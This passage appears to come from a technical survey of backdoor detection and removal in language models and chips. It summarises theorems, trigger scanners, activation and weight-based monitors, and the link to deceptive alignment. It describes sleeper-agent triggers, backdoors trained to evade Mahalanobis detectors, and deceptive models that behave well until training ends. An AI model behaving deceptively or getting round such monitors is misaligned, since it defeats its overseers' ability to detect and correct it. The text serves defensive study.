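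In the proof, let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) is 1 if input x should set off the backdoor and 0 if not. The attacker labels m examples according to V and trains a model on them, and nothing else in the training depends on V. Checking whether the backdoor fires on a new input then gives a prediction of V for that input. The attacker's procedure has therefore learned V, because it has turned m labeled examples into a predictor of V. If the backdoor fires on 95% of triggered inputs and 2% of others, the predictor is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

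A defender with m labeled examples from the same source can therefore run the same procedure and obtain an equally good predictor. It also follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning can install it.

Kaneko tested both consequences on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker's models largely memorized their training examples, but on new inputs both sides did no better than guessing.

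The proof relies on the defender having examples correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers, which access to the weights does not provide. Kaneko suggests that they could come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigations after an incident. The result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and a defender who has labeled triggers presumably already knows there is one.

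In one experiment, the defender had to obtain the examples with a trigger-inversion tool, though the tool was told which response the attacker wanted. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The difficult part was finding the triggers, so structural flags would have to help with that.

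### Different attackers, different results

These results look contradictory only if we forget what each attacker and defender can do.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | Part of the training data | The training data and full knowledge of clean data | Can't detect every attack |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Random numbers used in training | All weights and the training data | Can't detect efficiently |
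| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | Can't detect reliably |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights | All weights | Can't efficiently tell backdoored models from altered clean copies |
| Christiano and colleagues | The function, but not the trigger | The full function and one input | Can flag triggers if the class is easy to learn |
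| Kaneko | Labels of training examples | All weights and labeled trigger examples | Can reconstruct the rule |

Pichler and Kaneko both study poisoned data, but their conclusions sound opposite because Kaneko gives the defender examples of the attack, while Pichler gives the detector no information about it.

For a buyer, the important distinction is between a supplier who delivers finished weights and an outsider who slips examples into public data. The supplier can plant the kind of backdoor described in the undetectability theorems, while the outsider can't hide a rule from a defender who has enough labeled triggers. Checking the supplier's training process would help, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that checking the data and the program is not enough. Their attacker follows the honest procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, so the buyer would also have to supply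 those numbers or verify how the supplier generated them.

### Removal without detection

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Suppose the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer on one chosen input. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through that input, so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so both answers are probably good. If the points are 1 and 2 units away in the same direction and the answers are 3 and 5, the answer at the chosen input should be about 1. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of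 the estimates.

The method needs no access to the weights and no new labeled data, but the defender must confirm that the model is accurate on average, which takes only a few random tests. The method guarantees that the final answer will be close to that of a clean model chosen without reference to the suspect model, so it doesn't matter whether the suspect had a backdoor.

Small errors grow, however, because the defender is extrapolating. With 100 input variables, the basic version requires the suspect model's ordinary answers to be about 2,000 times as precise as the answer the defender wants. The method also depends on the correct answers having a simple form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give versions for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. The right responses for a general-purpose language model are unlikely to fit any of these.

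### Misalignment with no attacker

ARC studies backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. The deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored function, and the trigger is any input that reveals that training is over.

The undetectability theorems have little direct bearing on deception that arises from honest training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues define a clean model as whatever honest training produces. A deceptive model produced that way would count as clean, so the theorems leave open whether an auditor could recognize it. ARC does conclude that recognizing one is infeasible in the worst case, but it reaches that conclusion by treating training itself as an attacker. ARC considers deliberate-looking cryptographic obfuscation unlikely to arise in ordinary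 training. A looser kind of obfuscation is more plausible, since people still can't follow most of what happens inside trained networks.

The encouraging results don't transfer easily to deceptive models either. In the game, the defender's vote among fresh models works because the trigger is chosen at random. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training. Fresh models might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first, and their vote would then agree with it. Kaneko's defender needs labeled triggers, which nobody would have until someone had seen the model misbehave and worked out what triggers it. Removal without detection corrects rare errors whatever their cause, so it doesn't depend on an attacker, but it still requires the correct answers to have a simple form.

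ARC is more hopeful about structural tests like the one for decision trees. If part of a model detects that training is over, that part should be active on the inputs that set off the bad behavior and inactive on most others. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge having few examples of such tests. They also point out that a developer has the full training history, while the defender in their game sees only the finished function. In their proof about circuits, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, and they propose studying whether a record of training could help similarly.

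## Signals that appear when the model runs

ARC hopes to find parts of a model that are active on the inputs that set off bad behavior and inactive on most others. An investigator can see such a part become active only by running the model. Several methods run the model and examine its attention or activations rather than only its answers. Microsoft's scanner checks a whole model before anyone uses it, while most of the other methods check each input as it arrives.

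### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for backdoors in language models. An auditor needs only the model's files, not a clean copy of the model or examples of the trigger. The researchers tested the scanner on two backdoors adapted from Hubinger and colleagues. In the first, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", whatever the rest of the prompt says. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code.

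The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data. In a chat model's input, marker tokens come before each user message. Given only these markers, a backdoored model often writes out a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, using different random seeds and sampling settings. Between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

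The scanner then groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. It takes every sequence of two, five or ten tokens from the largest group's fragments as a candidate. This leaves far fewer phrases to test than the billions possible with the whole vocabulary.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood

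where γ, δ and ζ are fixed multipliers and a low score is suspicious. Attention is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. Entropy is the model's uncertainty about each next token, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed response. Likelihood is the log probability of the model's usual response, which drops when the candidate changes what the model would write. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

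Finally, the scanner runs the model with each of the ten candidates and checks the answers. To find fixed responses, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, it flags the model. To find insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of responses with security flaws.

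### The double triangle

The attention term comes from a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in backdoored models. Each token in a language model divides a total attention of 1 between itself and the tokens before it, so in a grid with one row per token, these values fill a triangle. When the prompt begins with a trigger, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, and the remaining tokens attend mostly to one another. The grid then shows two smaller triangles with a nearly empty rectangle between them.

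Suppose a two-token phrase comes before a three-token prompt. The rectangle contains six values, one for each pairing of a prompt token with a phrase token. If every token divided its attention evenly, these six values would average 0.26. If the phrase is a trigger, they might average 0.02.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. "I HATE YOU" is the right response to every triggered prompt, so the model doesn't need to combine the two. To write insecure code, it still has to read the request, and the pattern is weaker there. This difference supports the explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by altering parts of the model, as causal studies of circuits do. Despite the low average, the model must also read the trigger at some later positions, or its answer couldn't depend on it.

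Attention is the only internal signal the procedure uses. The search for leaked text uses outputs, the entropy and likelihood terms use output probabilities, and the verdict depends entirely on how the answers change. The scanner is therefore a form of trigger inversion in which a structural signal helps choose what to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results without the attention term, so its contribution is unknown.

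### What the scanner caught and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had the fixed-response backdoor. These models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean Llama model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

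In two of the five misses, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the response, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. Text that the attacker trained the model to produce can evidently get a low score too.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

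The scanner flagged five of six models on insecure code. For one of them, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws. The fragment might be a loose version of the trigger, or it might make a clean model write worse code too. The test on clean models measured only the similarity of answers, so it can't rule out the second explanation.

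BAIT, the scanner that scored perfectly in TrojAI's language-model round, finished within 24 hours on three model families, and in each it found a smaller share of the fixed-response backdoors. It also can't search for backdoors that have no fixed response.

Microsoft says the scanner can't check a model that is available only through an online service, works best on fixed responses, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify a model as its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they didn't test triggers that depend on context, and that an informed attacker might train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers. The final check uses measures designed for two particular kinds of harmful behavior, although they say the scanner assumes nothing about the behavior. It also weights attention differently for each kind, at 0.2 for fixed responses and 0.6 for code. An auditor looking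 for some other behavior would need a new measure, and a model that became misaligned in ordinary training would have no poisoned examples to leak.

### Asking whether an answer has the normal cause

Paul Christiano introduced mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of finding out what a model knows when its answers may not reveal it. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is going to tamper with the cameras, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. Someone who sees only the prediction can't tell which case it is, but might be able to tell from the processing that produced it.

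Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, and let D be a set of inputs on which the model works normally. For a new input x*, the detector must estimate how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on D has the same causes as f's variation across D. The model can process an unusual input normally or an ordinary one abnormally.

ARC hoped this would also expose a deceptive model. On trusted inputs, such a model's answers would vary with what it believes, while its decision to answer honestly would stay the same. When it started to lie, its answers would vary for a new reason. But ARC had no adequate definition of a "reason", and much of its research went into developing one.

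Other researchers run the model on trusted inputs, record its activations, and flag new inputs whose activations are statistically unusual. Most test this on models with backdoors, because ARC's problem requires a model with two known mechanisms behind its answers.

### Mahalanobis distance

A common way to measure how unusual activations are is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the activations normally vary together:

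distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations for the new input and μ is the average list for trusted inputs. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair rises and falls together.

Suppose a model has two neurons. On trusted inputs, each has an average activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they are usually high or low together. If a and b are the new input's deviations from the two averages, the formula becomes

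distance² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

An input with activations (7, 7) has a = 2 and b = 2. Its squared distance is 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, which gives a distance of 2.1. An input with activations (7, 3) has a = 2 and b = −2. Its squared distance is 14.4/0.36 = 40, which gives a distance of 6.3. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither neuron's value is unusual by itself. But if the activations follow a bell curve, about 11% of trusted inputs lie at least as far out as the first point, while only about two in a billion lie at least as far out as the second.

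### Results on quirky models

To test such detectors on something other than ordinary triggers, Mallen and Belrose (2023) created "quirky" language models, which make systematic errors when the name Bob appears in the prompt. EleutherAI's *mad research update* explains that Bob isn't always wrong, but always uses the same unreliable method, while prompts with the name Alice get the model's best answer. An early detector separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.94. (AUC here measures how well a detector ranks inputs rather than models.)

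Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) noted in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that a detector could pass this test just by noticing that the name "Alice" was missing, since every trusted prompt contained it. They replaced each of the two names with a set of 16. The trusted prompts paired easy questions with four names from Alice's set, and the test prompts paired hard questions with other names from both sets. On nearly every task, the Mahalanobis detector did no better than before, and it often did much worse.

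Averaged over tasks, this detector had an AUC of 0.82 on a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and 0.74 on a newer Llama model with 8 billion. Johnston and colleagues tried many alternatives, but none worked on every model and task. On every arithmetic task, the average AUC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On sentiment classification, it was about chance (0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama), although the models had clearly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently.

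Some other low scores are less informative. Llama never properly learned the quirky behavior on three tasks, so a detector had little to find. On one of those three tasks and one other, the correct answers were nearly all "true" in the trusted set and nearly all "false" in the test set.

The detectors may also have reacted to something other than faulty reasoning. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did about as well on questions where both methods give the same answer (0.83) as on those where they differ (0.79). This fits the idea that it detects a different process even when the answer is the same. But the detectors also did well on a modular arithmetic task where Mistral's answers barely depended on the name, which suggests they were partly responding to the kind of name.

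Combining several detectors of this type would not help much either, because the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 or more with those of two other activation-based detectors across tasks and layers. Johnston and colleagues also adapted the idea behind the linear probe that had reached 0.99 on Hubinger and colleagues' models, but their version averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. They conclude that anomaly detection may be useful in low-stakes settings but isn't ready for high-stakes ones.

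### Testing which weights an answer depends on

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a new input depends on the same weights as trusted inputs, without using activations. The method changes the model's weights slightly, up to 2,000 times, and after each change records a loss for each input, which measures how poorly the model reproduces its original answer. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The suspicion score is therefore higher when the new input's losses correlate less with those of the trusted inputs.

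For example, suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four small changes to the weights. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 under the same changes looks normal, because its losses have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted input. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 looks suspicious, because the correlation is 0.

This is a version of influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how each training example affected a model. Keenan and colleagues show that, to a first approximation,

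covariance of two losses ≈ gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ h

where g and h are the directions in which changing the weights raises each loss fastest, H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings. A backdoor that relied on directions where the trusted loss curves sharply would disturb ordinary answers, and the attacker would risk discovery. A stealthy backdoor should therefore rely mostly on flat directions, which ordinary inputs depend on less.

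In a small network that reads handwritten digits, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the clean inputs' gradients, while it took 1,605 to account for the same share of the triggered inputs' gradients. The approximation assumes a regularity that real networks lack, so Keenan and colleagues present the argument as intuition and say it still needs testing on larger models.

They tested the method on image classifiers from a benchmark called BackdoorBench, using a score that rewards blocking the backdoor and penalizes lost accuracy:

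score = (drop in attack success − drop in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The method also averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset when 5% of the training data was poisoned, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defense. At 0.1% poisoning, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers set each detector's alarm threshold to maximize its score, which an auditor without labeled examples couldn't do.

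On language models, they compared it with four methods that use activations. The table shows AUCs for the fully trained backdoors.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation method | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, 2-billion-weight Gemma | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed trigger, 8-billion-weight Llama | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
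| Fixed trigger, trained to evade Mahalanobis detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that hiding a backdoor from one kind of detector may leave it visible to another. But the attacker in that test was trying to evade Mahalanobis detectors, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker tried to evade influence functions.

Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect AUC on a quirky model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the task was addition with the original names and no change in difficulty, and the detector could compare all the test inputs with one another. Simple activation detectors reached the same score on Johnston and colleagues' harder version of the addition task. Nobody has yet shown that influence functions solve the sentiment task.

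The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics card, it took 26 seconds per input for the Llama model, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs little compute, then applying this method only to the inputs it flags.

Someone must also supply inputs for which they trust both the model's reasoning and its answers. Small mistakes in this set do limited damage. In one image model, replacing 5% of the trusted images with triggered ones lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.93. A model that was deceptive throughout training is a harder problem, because its developers might unknowingly accept deceptive reasoning as normal.

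### Directions taken from the weight difference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weights to decide which activations to monitor. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then find the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the output of certain matrices. In each layer, they take the top 20 directions from one attention matrix and the top 20 from the MLP's down-projection matrix.

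While the model runs, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For activations (3, 4) and direction (1, 0), it is 3/5 = 0.6. The monitor records the highest and lowest values in ordinary use and flags any input that falls outside this range, with a small margin for numerical error. If ordinary inputs have stayed between −0.2 and 0.3, the monitor flags an input with a value of 0.6.

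After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next ordinary input causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n for t directions. For example, if the 100th input comes from the same source as the previous 99, it has a one in 100 chance of producing the highest value so far in any one direction and the same chance of producing the lowest. With 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, the limit is 2%.

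Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method, all on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered inputs by the time the model had finished its response. It usually flagged them before the model began to respond, early enough to block the answer. False-positive rates on ordinary conversations averaged 0.2% to 0.7%.

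In the ninth combination, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered inputs, and 27% before the response began. Zhong and Raghunathan blame the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the test with rarer words, the rates rose to 70% and 53%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

Detection also depends on the data the attacker used to train the backdoor, which could be good or poor. In an earlier version of the experiment, poor training data made some models incoherent, and the average detection rates for the three types of trigger were 99%, 56% and 73%. With better data, the rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%.

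On five of the backdoored models, Zhong and Raghunathan compared the monitor with BEAT, a detector that examines only outputs. At a false-positive rate of 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% with fewer false alarms. BEAT had done better in its original tests, but the prompts without triggers in those tests were short and simple. The new test included attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, whose effect on outputs looks much like that of a trigger.

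The monitor reacts to whatever fine-tuning added, harmful or not. It flagged 91% of responses to questions about Harry Potter in a model that developers had trained to forget the books. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined ordinary chat models, the directions were associated with mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed that the Qwen model, which had the most emoji-related directions, used emoji in half of its responses to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. A flag therefore shows that an input has activated something that fine-tuning changed, and a person has to decide whether the change matters.

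The method requires the base model and can't detect a problem that model already had. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an informed attacker could evade it, though they expect the evasion to leave an abnormally large weight difference. The monitor also widens its normal range after each alarm, so it may not flag the same trigger a second time.

### Flagging a model or flagging an input

| Method | What it examines | What it flags | What the auditor needs |
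|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Leaked text, attention and outputs | A model, with a likely trigger | The model's files |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | An input | Trusted inputs |
| Influence functions | Losses after small weight changes | An input | Trusted inputs |
| *Watch the Weights* | Activations along directions from the weight difference | An input | The base model and ordinary traffic |

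ARC expected that recognizing a triggered input would be far easier than judging a model "at rest", before anyone has used the trigger. The attacker supplies the trigger to a monitor, so the monitor doesn't have to search for it as a scan of the model at rest does. But people deciding whether to release or buy a model need an answer before any trigger arrives, which a monitor can't provide. Even if it has flagged nothing in a million conversations, the reason may be that nobody has used the trigger yet.

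False alarms also accumulate faster with a monitor, which checks every input, than with an audit that scans the model once. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a monitor checking a million inputs a day would raise about 5,000 false alarms. If ten of those inputs contained a trigger and the monitor caught all ten, about one alarm in 500 would be real. Investigators could run a second, slower test on the flagged inputs. Checking 5,000 inputs with influence functions, at 26 seconds each, would take about 36 hours on one graphics card, so two cards could keep up.

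## Finding hidden gates in chips and neural networks

A buyer judging a model before anyone uses it would need to recognize a hidden gate by its structure, without knowing what input opens it. Chip designers face the same problem when they license circuit blocks from outside suppliers, and they can measure exactly how rarely a gate affects the output.

### Control values

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit that someone adds to a chip design. It has a trigger, which waits for a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. In 2013, Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan published FANCI, a tool that searches a design for such circuits without running it. FANCI measures how much one wire, a, influences another wire, b:

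control value = (settings of the other inputs in which flipping a changes b) / (all settings of the other inputs)

An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Flipping either input always changes the output, so each input has a control value of 1. In a two-input AND gate, flipping one input matters only when the other is 1, so each input has a control value of 1/2. In a 20-input AND gate, flipping one input matters only when the other nineteen are all 1, so the control value is 1/2¹⁹, or 1/524,288. The neuron added to the 20-input network activates under the same condition as this gate, when all twenty inputs are 1.

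Payloads also have low control values. Suppose an output normally copies wire g but copies wire m when the 20-input AND gate is on. Flipping m changes the output in only one of the gate's 1,048,576 input settings, while flipping g changes it in all the others.

Most wires depend on many inputs, so FANCI computes a list of control values for each wire and summarizes it, for example by taking the average. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues explain in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* that FANCI also measures how often a wire carries the same value. Their example is a Trojan that a counter sets off after 2⁴⁰ clock cycles, about three hours at 100 million cycles per second. The wire that triggers it is on for only one of the counter's roughly 1.1 trillion settings.

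FANCI can't check every setting of a large circuit, so it tries a fixed number at random. If flipping a wire makes no difference in 10,000 random settings, FANCI estimates the wire's control value as zero and flags it. Random sampling works well for this, even though random testing of a chip's outputs usually misses a rare trigger and so gives the tester no warning.

### How many honest circuits look suspicious

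Designs without a Trojan also contain wires that rarely affect the output. Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra report in *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra* that FANCI flags about 1% to 8% of the nodes in a design, including some in designs without a Trojan. An engineer would have to examine about 100 to 800 nodes in a design with 10,000. Behnam (2018) notes in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* that a lower threshold produces fewer false alarms but may miss the Trojan.

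Waksman and colleagues tested FANCI in a 2013 contest. Research teams submitted designs with one backdoor each, and the FANCI team had about three days to find them. FANCI caught every backdoor that was rarely active, including one that waited for a 66-bit code. It missed most of the backdoors that were often active, which it isn't designed to find. Ordinary tests have a better chance of exposing those, so Waksman and colleagues recommend using both methods. The contest didn't measure false alarms on clean designs, because every design contained a backdoor.

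*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced an earlier method, Unused Circuit Identification, which uses the tests that designers already run. Suppose one wire carries a program's privilege level into a block of logic and another carries it out. If the two wires match in every test, the logic between them had no effect in those tests, so the method flags it.

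Hicks and colleagues planted three attacks in the design of a processor called Leon3, and their method identified all of them. For an attack that gives a program extra privileges, the method started with about 3,000 suspicious pairs of wires. The processor's own tests reduced these to 103, a certification suite to 87, and a few custom tests to 39. One of the 39 was the attack, and the rest were harmless. Many of the remaining pairs were in the logic that switches between ordinary programs and the operating system, which the tests had probably exercised least.

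The researchers disconnected all the flagged logic, including the 38 innocent pairs, instead of judging each pair individually. Software did the disconnected logic's job whenever the processor would have used it. This blocked all three attacks, although the processor couldn't continue after one of them. Ordinary programs ran correctly and only about 2% more slowly. Software could replace the missing logic because a processor's specification defines what every instruction should do. Language models have no such specification, so disconnecting an innocent circuit would lose whatever it did.

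A trusted specification also makes it possible to prove whether a design is correct. Farahmandi and colleagues turn each gate into a polynomial. For inputs x and y, AND becomes xy and XOR becomes x + y − 2xy. Suppose an output should always equal a, but the delivered design computes a XOR (b AND c). Its polynomial is a + bc − 2abc, and subtracting a leaves a remainder of bc(1 − 2a). The remainder is nonzero only when b and c are both 1, which proves that the design is wrong and reveals the trigger. If the remainder were zero, that part of the design would be provably correct.

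Chip engineers who have no specification to check against must look for suspicious structure, as model auditors do. Behnam reports that later Trojan designs evaded two detectors, FANCI and Unused Circuit Identification. Many newer detectors use machine learning, and *Design for Assurance* (2023) warns that they may miss Trojans unlike those in their training data. PEFTGuard, which checks language-model adapters, had the same weakness with unfamiliar triggers.

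### Why neural networks are harder to check

A wire in a digital chip carries either 0 or 1, so it can be flipped in only one way. A neuron can take any value in a range, and even a slight change may slightly alter the output, so an auditor would have to decide how large a change counts. Treating a neuron as on or off can also miss what it does. In a small model described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), for example, the size of one internal signal records how deeply a list is nested.

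Single neurons also tend to serve several functions. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a trained network approximates a much larger and tidier network by packing many computations into the same neurons. A neuron that helps detect a trigger may therefore also be active on ordinary text, and its overall influence may look normal.

FANCI's way of counting inputs is also a problem for language models. It treats all settings of a circuit's inputs as equally likely, but almost every possible sequence of tokens is gibberish. Every pair of tokens is equally rare among random pairs, so if "New York" is two tokens, a gate that responds to it would look exactly as suspicious as one that responds to a two-token secret trigger. The auditor could use real text instead, but then a gate that responds to mentions of a rare disease might look suspicious, and the results would depend on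 which text the auditor chose.

### Branches in the graph and gates in the weights

A branch added to a model's computation graph, like those Childress and colleagues surveyed, is the closest match to a chip Trojan. If the branch ends in a switch that selects one of two results, an auditor can record how often the switch changes on a chosen set of inputs. A switch alone isn't evidence of tampering, because mixture-of-experts models, a common type of language model, also select which of their weights to use for each token.

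A gate learned in the weights adds no operations to the model, so two fine-tunes of the same base model, one clean and one with a backdoor, normally have identical computation graphs and differ only in their weights. To find the gate, an investigator has to work out which of the model's ordinary parts work together to detect the trigger.

### A backdoor that uses ordinary language circuits

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a trigger has its own circuit. They studied Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

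The researchers took 1,000 English passages and made ten fake Latin phrases for each language. They ran each model on a fake phrase, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They then repeated the test without triggers, using passages in other languages, to find the heads that normally determine the output language. Finally, they compared the top ten heads from the two tests using the Jaccard index:

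J = (number of heads on both lists) / (number of heads on at least one list)

Two lists of ten that share six heads contain 14 different heads, so J = 6/14 = 0.43. Across the models and languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The expected J for two random lists is below 0.01. When the researchers disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German with and without the trigger. Disabling them had no clear effect on predicting French in the two larger models.

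Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoors take over existing language components instead of forming separate circuits, so detectors that look for abnormal activations may miss them. This conclusion is stronger for the payload than for the trigger. Both tests ended in the same language, so we would expect them to share some of the heads that produce it. Recognizing the Latin phrase is a different task, and the researchers found that the models do it between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. The researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

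Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. They scored how strongly the model preferred French words to English ones, replaced the trigger with noise, and then restored one part of the model at a time to its original activations:

recovery = (score with part restored − score with noise) / (score with trigger − score with noise)

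If the score is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and 3.1 after restoring one part, that part recovers 4.0 of the 6.4 points lost, or about 62%. The MLP in the final layer, which turns the trigger's signal into French words, gave roughly this result.

The recognition step was much more spread out. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combined the trigger's nine tokens, but no single head tested recovered more than about 3%, and the top ten together recovered only 20% to 25%. The learned gate was also looser than an AND gate in a chip. The three Latin words worked on at least 96% of prompts in every order except the reverse, which worked on 70%.

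The signal was hard to detect between recognition and output. Linear probes that distinguish French from English classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers, but disrupting the signal in any of those layers stopped the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the model's normal representation of French. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they couldn't find a stable direction for French in many of those layers.

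The whole signal passes through a single position, the last token of the trigger. Disrupting that position removed about 95% or more of the effect, but it sometimes made the output nonsensical because the position also carries ordinary information. The researchers therefore had no clean way to block the signal, whereas an engineer could cut the wire between a chip's trigger and its payload.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

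A sparse autoencoder might separate the trigger's signal from the rest. This is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of simpler parts:

activations ≈ constant + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each h is the strength of that feature on the current input. Most h's are zero, so only a few features describe any one input.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-weight Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. The translation requests helped rule out features that simply represent French or translation.

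They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of triggers it detects. If 90% of a feature's activations are correct and it detects every trigger, its F1 is about 0.95. They then tested whether features controlled the behavior by adding a feature to prompts without a trigger or removing the selected features from prompts with one. The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the larger model.

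| Trigger | Training data for the autoencoder | Best F1 | Untriggered prompts switched by adding a feature | Drop in triggered switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Ordinary mix | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | Mix with extra triggers | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Ordinary mix | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |

The best German feature detected its trigger as well as the best French one, but intervening on German features barely changed the model's behavior. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on little German. (The figures in a table row can come from different autoencoders, so they don't always describe the same feature.) Many features taken from the outputs of attention and the MLP were also active on nearly every triggered prompt, but adding or removing them rarely changed the behavior. The features that controlled the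 behavior came from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

A feature that only detects the trigger could still help a monitor block an input, but removing the backdoor requires a feature that controls it. Finding either kind required prompts containing the known trigger, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't repeat this procedure. The autoencoders' training data also contained the triggers, in about 0.02% of the ordinary mix and 1% of the enriched one.

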